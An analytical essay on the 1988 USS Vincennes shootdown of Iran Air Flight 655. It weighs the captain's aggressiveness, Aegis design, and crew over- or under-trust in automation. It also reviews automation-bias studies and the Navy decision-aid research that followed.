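Other critics think earlier choices matter more than the mistakes in the last few minutes. Commander Carlson of the frigate Sides made this case in a professional magazine in September 1989. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as writing that he had watched Vincennes for a month and had the impression that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit." Cox agrees that Rogers handled the ship aggressively, and reports that Rogers repeatedly pressed Less, the force commander, for a more active role than air defense.

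*USS Vincennes Case Study*, by David Evans (U.S. Naval Institute, 1993), describes an incident on 2 June, the second day of the ship's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. Rogers took control of Sides and ordered it to fall in about 1,500 yards behind the Iranians. Captain Robert Hattan, whom Carlson was about to relieve, protested that this would inflame the situation. The headquarters in Bahrain agreed with Hattan, released Sides and told Vincennes to back off. Rogers's book, *Storm Center*, dated the incident to 14 June and presented him as the cautious one. He later accepted that the date was wrong.

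According to Evans, the pilot of the helicopter that came under fire on the morning of 3 July admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of the Iranian boats. His orders were to stay at least four miles away. Rogers headed north at high speed. He told Evans that he wanted the helicopter back under the protection of his air defenses, but it could fly three times as fast as the ship could sail, and his missiles already covered it. He gave the *Navy Times* a different reason, that he lost contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles.

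The exchange that followed is the most damaging evidence against Rogers. At 0639 UTC he asked permission to fire on the boats. Less's command told him to verify that they were not leaving, and Vincennes replied that they were closing. According to Evans, the ship crossed into Iranian waters at about 0640 and received permission at 0641, but the boats did not turn toward it until 0642. Because Less's command had asked whether the boats were leaving, the answer would have misled anyone who could not see the track. It may still have been literally true, since the distance to a boat shrinks when a faster ship chases it.

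The accusations reached a wide audience in July 1992, when *Newsweek* published "Sea of Lies" by John Barry and Roger Charles. Barry and Charles accused the government of a cover-up and of fighting a secret naval war with Iran, according to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. Crowe angrily denied the accusations. Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* (1992) reported that he had already refuted one of the main claims, that American forces had secretly seized several Iranian vessels.

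Another claim from the article conflicts with the inquiry's record. *USS Viccenes*, a short paper on the case, quotes *Newsweek* as saying that Captain Richard McKenna, who directed surface operations for Less, told Rogers to send his helicopter north but keep the ship farther south. In Fogarty's timeline, McKenna's command ordered the ship itself north at 0412 UTC. McKenna may have given more than one order that morning, but the record does not show that Rogers simply disobeyed.

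Rogers replied to Evans in print that both American ships were in international waters when he judged the boats hostile, and that the right of self-defense then allowed him to enter Iranian waters. By Evans's timeline, the first claim is just about right, because Rogers asked to fire a minute before he entered Iranian waters. But Rogers had changed his position, since Evans quotes him as having insisted that the ships were "at no time" in Iranian territorial waters.

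Crowe conceded to Congress in 1992 that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, and he defended the entry as innocent passage, the right of ships to cross another country's waters peacefully. That description fits poorly because the cruiser was on its way to a gun battle.

Rogers had a better answer to Carlson. He wrote that if Carlson had understood the situation as well as he later claimed, he should have told Rogers, the officer in tactical command. Carlson partly accepted this. He told Evans that he bore some responsibility because he had not pushed for a second look at the track.

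The case against Rogers explains why his crew were under fire and short of time, and it helps explain why the airliner seemed to be heading for the ship. By 0654 his maneuvers had brought Vincennes to within a mile of the center of the airway, so an airliner on its usual route would pass almost overhead. But aggressiveness does not explain the military code or the report of a descent, and a captain who was simply eager to shoot would not have held his fire at 20 miles.

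### The ship as a system

Rochlin saw the ship, its crew, its procedures and its computers as one system, so he rejected the choice between human and machine failure. In his view, the system failed because it shot down an airliner, and whether a person or a part failed last was a detail. He called the claim that Aegis worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all" and compared it to saying that an operation succeeded but the patient died. He did not accept stress as an excuse, because battle always brings stress and he considered a warship that cannot cope with it a bad weapon, however well its radar works.

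Rochlin's research group had watched crews run the combat centers of American aircraft carriers during exercises. On a carrier, the equipment fed information to the tactical action officer, who built it into a single picture of the threat. Rochlin thought that on Vincennes the missile system had become central instead, the tactical action officer was one more input, and the captain mainly decided whether to let the system fire.

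That is only partly right about 3 July, because putting the air picture together was the job of the ship's adviser, who was overloaded.

Rochlin was more convincing when he compared Vincennes, whose crew accepted false information as true, with the frigate Stark, whose crew missed a real threat. A captain who becomes quicker to act on warnings will also act on more false ones.

Two theories of accidents bear on his argument. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, applies to technology that is complex and "tightly coupled," meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. In such technology, small faults will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster before anyone can stop it. High reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters point to organizations, such as the crews of nuclear aircraft carriers, that have run dangerous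 technology with very few accidents. These organizations train hard, study their mistakes and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

The false military code closely fits normal accident theory, because the misplaced query gate, the probable reply from the airfield and the unusual atmospheric conditions would each have been harmless alone. The report that the aircraft was descending fits the theory poorly, because the correct altitude was on display and anyone could have foreseen that an operator under fire might misread it. High reliability theory is more useful for understanding what happened to the officer who suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. A crew used to deferring to whoever had the best information would have asked him what he had seen.

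In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway (1992) offered another system explanation. She used regression and correlation to compare the heights, ranges and speeds the crew remembered with the ship's data. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart, which supported Rogers's claim that they had looked up the airliner's old track number, 4474, after it had been reassigned to a distant Navy plane. She thought the main reason was a lack of negative feedback, meaning signals that show people their error in time to correct it. She gave stress less weight than Fogarty had.

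Dotterway's point about feedback holds even if the crew never confused two aircraft, because the consoles did not warn them that a typed label disagreed with the transponder record. The theory about track numbers is less secure. Statistics can show that the crew's wrong memories resemble another aircraft's data, but not that anyone looked at those data before the ship fired. She also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer.

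By 1993 Rogers was presenting the theory as settled. He wrote that analysts had agreed on it, that the Navy taught it at its Aegis training center, and that the other plane had been descending and accelerating. Evans objected that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before the old number reappeared on his screens. His point about the announcement is fair, but Rogers turned the firing key minutes later and could have heard a wrong altitude in between.

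### Software built without its users

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the cause in software development more than a decade before the shootdown. He argues that military software becomes prone to accidents when its users can comment only near the end of development. Under the "waterfall" method, the buyer and the contractor settle the requirements first, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the software in sequence. By the time sailors try it, changing the basic design is too slow and expensive. Ding expects this to produce awkward displays, undiscovered dangers, and known dangers that nobody fixes.

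The Navy gave the main Aegis contract to the RCA Corporation in 1969. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He wanted the Aegis display to show how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He also recalled that the Navy took little part. RCA sent the Navy a document listing the software requirements, and Navy representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours.

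Ding also cites the General Accounting Office, which found that crews in Aegis tests could work out roughly when an attack would come and from where. One clue was that other aircraft left the area shortly before the attack. The office did its interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

He does not deny that the crew made mistakes, but he claims that the development process set them up to fail and that investigators overlooked that process. By his count, the official report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

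The theory is plausible, but little evidence connects it to Vincennes. The argument over the height indicator rests on one engineer's memory. It also does not fit the theory perfectly, because Jaffe, who already worked for the contractor, was the kind of experienced user whose advice the designers supposedly lacked. More meetings with sailors would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on what they said.

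Ding also describes Aegis as automating target classification, which overstates its role in identifying Flight 655. By contrast, the software in the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 itself misclassified friendly aircraft.

### What might have changed the outcome

To compare these explanations, it helps to remove one factor at a time and ask whether Rogers would still have fired. The answers below are judgments, since they cannot be tested.

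| Change | Would firing have been less likely? | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false military code | Probably | The first thing the adviser told Rogers about the aircraft was that it was an F-14, and Less gave the same identification as his first reason for agreeing | Crowe thought an unidentified aircraft that kept coming would have received the same treatment |
| No report of a descent | Somewhat | Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal | Rogers already had permission and was almost out of time |
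| Height trend on the large screen | Somewhat | The one officer known to have noticed the climb suggested an airliner | Correct heights were already on the consoles, and nobody followed up his suggestion |
| No surface battle | Very probably | The day before, USS Halsey warned away a real Iranian F-14 | One encounter is a small sample, and its details may have differed |
| A different default label | Slightly | The crew would have needed a reason to call the aircraft an enemy | The Iranian P-3 carried the same label, and the crew left it alone |
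| A different crew | Possibly | Carlson judged the aircraft no threat | He was not in a gun battle, and the Navy had given Vincennes top readiness ratings |

Removing the surface battle makes the biggest difference. Crowe wrote that the airliner "logically appeared to have a direct relationship" to the fighting, and without the fighting there would have been no such suspicion. The ship would not have heeled over in a hard turn, and the adviser would have had only aircraft to describe to Bahrain. Several of the other errors would also have been less likely, so one cannot add up the rows of the table as if they were separate causes.

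This supports Rogers's critics only to the extent that he brought on the battle. Crowe gave the battle just as much weight but thought the Iranians had started it. The timing of the boats' turn counts against that view, though the shots at the helicopter came first.

The best factor to fix may be different from the one that contributed most to the shootdown. The Navy could not guarantee that its ships would never fight near an airliner, but it could change a screen or a labeling rule before the next deployment.

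### A working machine and a poor design

Aegis could have worked even if its design contributed to the shootdown. Ding points out that engineers usually say software has failed when it does not meet its requirements. Nobody has shown that Aegis fell short of its requirements on 3 July.

A system can meet its requirements and still lack something its crew will need, such as a query gate that follows the selected aircraft. "It functioned as designed" means only that the builders followed the design, which may still have been unsuited to a crowded gulf with an airport 47 miles away.

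Blaming the design can also go too far. In hindsight, critics can find a missing feature behind almost any human mistake, so they have to show that the feature would have changed what somebody did. This is fairly easy to show for the gate. If it had followed the airliner, the operator would probably have seen only a civilian code and had no reason to announce an F-14. It is harder to show for the height trend, because the man who reported a descent already had the correct height in front of him.

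Testing target-recommendation software against written requirements would therefore leave the same gap. The software could pass every such test and still present its answers in a way that leads a tired crew to misread them. Only a test with real operators under realistic pressure could reveal that problem.

### Who answered for it

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. The only penalty put in a letter was Crist's censure of the officer coordinating the ship's air defense. Crist rejected Fogarty's first recommendation, citing the paragraph on the censure, which suggests that Fogarty had advised against any such discipline.

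One public copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report preserves the paragraph in which Crowe explained why he wanted the letter withdrawn, with the officer's name blacked out. Crowe did not think the officer's performance amounted to culpability. He also pointed out that a letter of this kind, a mild rebuke, is supposed to be private. It stays out of the officer's record and is meant to teach him something. Crowe argued that nobody could issue it in that spirit when the case had drawn worldwide attention.

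Rogers kept his command and retired in August 1991. Rochlin, citing *The Washington Post*, notes that Rogers and the ship's weapons officer received decorations for their service on 3 July, and that the citations did not mention the airliner. According to Evans, everyone aboard Vincennes and Montgomery received a combat action ribbon.

Rogers maintained that the Navy had held him "fully and completely accountable," because the inquiry examined every detail and could have led to criminal proceedings. But Evans wrote that under military law a commander can be held accountable for a mistake that is not a crime. When a congressman asked Crowe in 1992 whether he found any fault with Rogers, Crowe replied that he had found no "mal-performance of a criminal nature," which did not settle whether Rogers had commanded well.

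Carlson told Evans he suspected that the investigators hadn't blamed him for keeping quiet because they would then have had to ask why Rogers was in that fight at all, and why Less had given Rogers permission. Carlson had no proof of this. But the inquiry did treat Less as one of the parties under investigation, and it cleared him.

The Navy had demoted the captain of Stark, who failed to defend his ship in time, but it took no action against the captain of Vincennes, who fired on an airliner. An officer comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that holding fire was the bigger risk to his career.

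## Did the crew trust the machine too much or too little?

The Navy concluded that Aegis had worked, but writers on military AI still disagree about whether the crew trusted it too much or too little. Some say the crew believed a computer that had misidentified the aircraft, while others say the computer had identified it correctly and the crew refused to believe it. Both ideas go back to August 1988, when Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the Navy's fear that Aegis would be blamed and reported leaked findings that overwrought sailors had misread the system's radar data.

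The Navy should teach crews to doubt computers if they believe them too readily, and to rely on computers more if they ignore them. Training based on the wrong diagnosis could make the next mistake more likely.

### The argument that they trusted it too much

Singer (2009) argued in *In the Loop?* that people had begun to leave "the loop" of wartime decisions long before armed robots arrived. His example was Aegis, which had four modes, ranging from "semi-automatic," in which people worked with the system to judge when and at what to shoot, to "casualty," in which the system did whatever it calculated would keep the ship from being hit. Vincennes was in semi-automatic mode, which gave the computer the least freedom.

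In Singer's account, the computer marked the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14 and therefore an assumed enemy. The crew trusted the symbol more than the hard data, and none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew was "willing to challenge the computer's wisdom." Singer concluded that people in such a system have only a veto, which they are reluctant to use.

The defense analyst Elsa Kania made much the same argument nine years later in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018). She wrote that Aegis had misidentified the airliner and that the crew had trusted the system too much to question it. She contrasted them with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false.

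Much of this conflicts with the inquiry's record. Crew members, not the computer, had entered both labels, and they had marked the aircraft as an assumed enemy before anyone called it an F-14. One officer did suggest aloud that it was a commercial aircraft. Singer also wrote that the crew could fire without asking senior officers only because the Navy had so much confidence in Aegis. But the crew told Rear Admiral Less what they intended to do, and he agreed.

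Contrasting the computer with the "hard data" is also a problem, because on Vincennes the hard data came from the computer. An officer who distrusted Aegis the way Petrov distrusted his warning system would have had less reason to believe that the aircraft was climbing, and so less reason to doubt his colleagues, as he needed to do to save the airliner.

The argument fits some of what happened. The identification supervisor came close to automation bias when he accepted the military code on his panel without checking it against the ship's automatic record. But the example is awkward, because the panel was probably showing a genuine reply that he had matched to the wrong aircraft.

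The clearest cases of too much trust in Aegis involve officers who were not aboard Vincennes. According to Cox, Commander Carlson of the frigate Sides thought the aircraft was harmless but did not share this view because he assumed that Vincennes had a better radar picture than he did. Less's confidence in Aegis had also made him more willing to approve the engagement. Both men gave the crew's reports more credit because the cruiser had Aegis.

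That kind of trust could easily recur with AI. If officers elsewhere know that a unit uses good recognition software, they may assume the software supports every identification the unit sends out, including one that a sailor typed in. Carlson's silence shows how much harm this can do, since he was well placed to make Rogers reconsider.

### The argument that they trusted it too little

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take the opposite view. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output and relied on their own wrong judgment. They use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, which gets more attention from diplomats. For example, a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024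 urges states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias.

Their source for the claim about Aegis is *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report states that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending, and it cites a single article for this, by Anthony Tingle, an American lieutenant colonel.

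*The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (Tingle, 2019), a 2018 article that Taiwan's defense ministry republished in Chinese, made a narrower claim. Tingle wrote that the Aegis data showed a steady climb and a Mode III transponder code, which he described as the kind airliners use. He did not write that Aegis had declared the aircraft civilian. Later writers strengthened the claim as they repeated it. The CSET report described the transponder code as an identification, and by 2026 it was being described as an output that the crew had rejected.

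Even the code was far from proof that the aircraft was an airliner. The CSET report also includes a table of Aegis functions that fits poorly with the claim. According to the table, in manual identification mode the user evaluates each track and assigns it an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile. In another mode, the software assigns these identities itself, but the table does not list "civilian airliner" as one of them. No display on Vincennes identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

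The argument has better support if it is limited to the altitude, because anyone who had believed the figure shown on a console over the spoken reports on the circuit would have been right.

Few, if any, of the crew clearly preferred their own judgment of the altitude to the machine's. The operators who broadcast the warnings relied on the machine for the altitudes they read out. If the tactical information coordinator misread his display, he still thought he was reporting what it showed. Rogers and his adviser may never have looked at the displayed altitude.

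Cox accepts the theory about the reused track number. He writes that Rogers asked about track 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots. The evidence for this theory is weak, but if it is right, the person who answered trusted the computer and got accurate information about the wrong aircraft, so more trust in the computer would not have helped.

### A comparison with the Patriot missile

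The CSET report by Kahn and colleagues compares Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, with the Army's Patriot air-defense system, which can perform similar tasks automatically, and argues that the two services taught their crews opposite habits. The Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and made them responsible for it.

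In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified allied aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. According to the CSET report, in some of the Patriot incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. Singer and Kania thought the same thing had happened on Vincennes, and both also cite the Patriot shootdowns. Patriot is a better example than Vincennes of people approving a machine's mistaken identification.

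The evidence that the Navy had taught its crews to be skeptical of Aegis is weaker. Kahn and colleagues quote a warning in a Navy training manual that IFF equipment may not be working properly. But the manual dates from September 1991, more than three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. And according to the same passage, if time is short and sailors can't get the correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that followed this advice would distrust the equipment and still treat an airliner as a threat.

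### What the crew trusted

Neither "too much" nor "too little" describes the whole case, because the crew treated different pieces of information differently.

| Information | Where it came from | What the crew did with it | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising altitude | Radar and the aircraft's transponder | Broadcast it correctly in warnings, but some reported a descent near the end | Too little trust, or a misreading |
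| Civilian code | The ship's automatic queries | Reasoned that a fighter could send one too | Too little weight on useful but inconclusive evidence |
| Military code | A panel that one man operated by hand | Accepted it | Too much trust in one reading |
| "Unknown assumed enemy" | An operator following a standing rule | Left it in place | Reliance on a rule |
| "F-14" | A crew member who typed it | Treated it as established | Reliance on colleagues |

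Tingle's view that people may trust machines but trust other people more fits the evidence better than either camp's. It matches the account of the adviser, who said he reacted to people he knew and not to data. In an endnote to the CSET report, Kahn and colleagues also mention two other possible explanations from later Navy research, the design of the Aegis displays and confirmation bias, which is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

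General advice to trust the computer either more or less would therefore have done this crew little good. The computer's altitude reading was right, but the "F-14" label on the screen, which looked like part of the computer's output, was wrong. The crew needed to know which items a sensor had measured and which a person had entered.

An AI aid would add its own guesses to the measurements and typed labels on the screen. If all three appeared in the same style, users would still have trouble telling them apart.

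### Measuring the two mistakes

One accident can't show how often people trust a machine too much or too little. Researchers have tried to measure this with a much simpler task, in which people decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile and then receive advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners tend to be overconfident. As they expected, people with a moderate background in AI had the highest chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

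These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so 25% is not a rate of automation bias. The study also used members of the public to learn about military decisions. Horowitz and Kahn defended this choice by saying there was no reason to expect people who do such identification work to perform it differently.

The 2026 study tested that assumption. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. They were among 529 students in a compulsory international relations course and earned a very small amount of course credit for taking part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who, like the cadets, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

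Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to classify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.

Participants then got a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst." The researchers described this adviser on screen as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they chose at random whether its advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or change it. In some rounds they got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

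Kahn and colleagues measured the two mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. They counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and failing to follow a correct one as algorithm aversion.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
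| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all rounds counted, including those where the AI was right. The last row covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals (15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets) do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

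### A problem with the aversion figures

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds does not match this. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the results. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, against 516 in the results.

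The totals therefore seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the participant. The AI must have agreed fairly often, since the researchers randomized whether its advice was right. A sample screen in the paper's appendix shows an adviser agreeing with the participant's first answer.

If so, many people counted in the study as rejecting correct advice had answered correctly and kept their answer. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, and the reported percentages would mean that both groups "rejected" its advice in around nine out of ten of those rounds, which is hard to believe as a measure of distrust.

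This undermines the study's conclusions that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups and that cadets and the public were about equally averse. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%, so the cadets probably had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. The two groups could therefore have similar totals but differ in how willing they were to accept a correction.

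Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that they can't separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers. But someone who already agrees with the AI can't be showing aversion to it.

The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, because participants counted as following the advice only if they changed an answer. The true rates may be higher than 18.2% and 8.3%, since some participants had probably made the same mistake before seeing the AI's advice and had nothing to change.

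### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. This is sensible, because testing is a better reason to trust advice than the kind of adviser giving it. The matched public sample did not respond significantly to either description.

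But the statistical model offers little evidence that knowledge of AI made the difference. Once the model accounted for who was a cadet, neither background in AI, attitudes to it, nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice.

Something else about the cadets, such as their military training or how the academy selects students, may explain their results. The two groups also differed in nationality, and the surveys were three years apart, a period of rapid change in AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove what caused the difference, but they argue that the gap in time matters little because recognizing an aircraft from a picture does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously so of the decision to accept an AI's advice.

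### How much carries over to a warship

In the experiment, each person worked alone, looked directly at the aircraft and read the advice on a screen. The main difficulties on Vincennes were hearing excited colleagues repeat information and having to guess whether it came from software or a person. The experiment included neither, so it can't show how either group would have handled them.

The participants also chose only between "friendly" and "enemy," but Flight 655 was a neutral aircraft that the crew mistook for an enemy.

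No one in the study was in danger, either. On a warship, wrongly rejecting a warning of attack could kill the crew, and wrongly accepting it could kill strangers. Fear of dying might make sailors quicker to accept a recommendation of "enemy" than one of "friendly." The study's main results combine wrong "enemy" and wrong "friendly" recommendations, so they do not show whether people accept one more readily than the other even when they are safe.

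Another difference is the quality of the advice. The adviser in the experiment was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring it. No military would knowingly field such a system. A useful one would be right most of the time, and its users would get used to agreeing with it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The 8.3% for cadets could therefore be too low for officers who have worked with a good system for months.

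Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more willing to defend that answer. A commander who sees the software's label first has no earlier judgment to compare it with. Asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the label might be an easy safeguard, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from it whether the order matters.

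The study gives a reason not to assume that soldiers will respond to AI as the public does, but much less reason to expect that a ship's crew would do as well as the cadets, who were about 22 years old on average. The air console operators on Vincennes were enlisted sailors, and the officers who advised and decided had years of service. Kahn and colleagues recommend further experiments with non-commissioned officers and later-career officers, and suggest testing teams. To resemble Vincennes, a team experiment would need one person to read the software's output and report it aloud to another, who would then decide whether to fire.

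## Decision aids built to prevent a repeat

The shootdown led the Navy to start a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran experiments with teams of officers in the 1990s. Its researchers built a prototype display to help a captain and his tactical action officer judge which aircraft threatened their ship. More recently, researchers have cited Vincennes as a reason to use AI for the same job.

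### The TADMUS display

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the program to the attack on the frigate Stark as well as the Vincennes shootdown. The Stark's captain had taken an attacker for harmless, so an aid that simply made crews slower to shoot would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm on the Stark.

The researchers began by studying how officers made decisions. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers judged situations mostly by matching them to ones they had met before. Much less often, they built a story to explain facts that fitted no familiar pattern.

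Experienced officers then worked through simulated crises on their existing equipment, and some of their mistakes closely resembled those on Vincennes. They got the direction of an altitude change wrong, confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first view of a threat regardless of what they learned later. Nobody in the simulator was in danger, so errors like the false reports that Flight 655 was descending can happen without fear of death, and a heavy load on memory may be enough to cause them.

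The researchers wanted to support officers without automating their decisions. One panel of the display plotted an aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its past movements when an officer selected it. Another used an arrow to show whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, much like the words Crowe had wanted on the large screen.

The prototype did produce its own threat assessment, but a panel called "basis for assessment" laid out the evidence for and against it. The panel also listed what was unknown and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, he might have to assume that it carried a weapon.

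That last item could have mattered for Flight 655. American intelligence had no evidence that Iranian F-14s carried anti-ship missiles, and the panel could have shown Rogers that he was assuming they did. But it would also have listed the false military code as evidence of a threat, unless someone had already caught the mistake.

### What the experiment measured

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight teams of expert Navy officers. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions, for a total of 32 runs, and had to deal with many ambiguous aircraft in a short time. Each team ran two missions with only its usual displays and two with the prototype as well. At set moments, the researchers asked the captain and tactical action officer which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

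Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission, but not late in it, perhaps because the danger was obvious by then. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They exchanged less sensor data by voice, and a smaller share of their clarifying questions was about height, speed or transponder codes.

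The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They were less keen on a panel that showed how well an aircraft matched a template for known threats, and the researchers dropped that panel from the next version. The officers also asked to be able to override the system's threat assessments.

These results are weaker evidence that the display would prevent another Flight 655. Prompter self-defense would have helped the Stark more than the airliner. Morrison and colleagues do not report how many neutral aircraft the teams wrongly engaged, with or without the prototype. After the test, the officers said they thought the panel of evidence for and against would help them avoid such mistakes, but this was only their opinion. The researchers could not measure the panels separately, so the experiment does not show whether any one of them improved decisions.

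A final experiment was under way in 1999. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams on ordinary simulated consoles with eight that also had the display and about five and a half hours of training. When they wrote the paper, four teams had finished and there were no results to report. The program also produced a self-paced computer course in tactical decisions. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris described it at a time when the Navy wanted to do more of its training aboard ship.

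It is unclear whether the Navy ever installed the TADMUS display on its warships. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) reports that Navy researchers had by 2001 built new consoles that corrected faults in the existing Aegis ones. The new consoles improved performance and let a ship run air defense with two or three fewer people. Evidently, Aegis consoles were still causing errors and overload more than a decade after the shootdown.

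### Matching AI to the kill chain

A group at the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California, studied the use of AI across the whole "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The project began with a report by six master's students, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), which listed four incidents to show the need for AI. One was the Vincennes shootdown. The others were two collisions and a grounding, in which nobody fired a weapon, so only Vincennes bears on whether AI would improve decisions to shoot.

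The students' advisers joined them in publishing the results in 2023. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, divided the chain into 28 functions, such as "identify" and "verify rules of engagement." They considered eight methods, from linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, to neural networks. For each function they asked four questions:

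- What kind of output does the function need?
- What kind of learning do the available data allow?
- How well must people be able to understand the result?
- How many input variables are there?

On each question, a method scored +1 if it suited the function well, 0 if it was usable but not ideal, and −1 if it was a poor fit, so totals could range from −4 to 4. Clustering, which sorts data into similar groups, scored 4 for confirming that a weapon had hit, while neural networks scored −1.

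Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the scores by subjective judgment. The final map includes only four methods, all fairly simple. The recommended method on the map for identifying a target is either logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a category, or association, which finds if-then rules in data.

None of the four questions is about how often a method gives the right answer, so a method could get the highest rating for aircraft identification without ever having identified an aircraft. Johnson and colleagues report no working aid and no test with sailors. They cite the Vincennes shootdown as motivation, but they misdate it to 1998 and do not try any method on the ship's data. They fairly describe the work as a starting point for research.

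Others at the same school had already built working programs, though only for simulated aircraft. Ozkan and colleagues describe three of them. One identified aircraft from cues such as origin, height, air corridor and transponder codes. On average, it took 17 to 20 seconds to correctly identify a civilian aircraft and 11 to 13 seconds for a hostile one. It was about ten times as fast as people and agreed with the experts' final identifications.

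However, the researchers had written the rules for how those aircraft behaved. Airliners took off from neutral areas, and hostile aircraft took off from areas where the crew expected threats, unless they were posing as airliners. Flight 655 did not fit that pattern because it took off from an airfield that fighters also used.

Another program simulated the crew. It scored each contact and interpreted the score according to the threat level the user had set. A contact that scored 460 was neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. A warning like the one about the July 4 weekend could therefore have changed an aircraft's label without changing its score.

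### Four aids applied to Flight 655

The following account is a reconstruction. Vincennes had none of these aids, and their rules are assumptions applied to the recorded data.

The simplest aid would show the altitude trend, for example by displaying "climbing" whenever an aircraft had gained at least 500 feet over the past minute. It would have shown "climbing" by 0648 and still shown it when Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05, because the smallest gain between the recorded minute marks was 840 feet. An alarm that sounded only for a descent would have stayed silent throughout, and nobody in the room would have noticed that it hadn't sounded.

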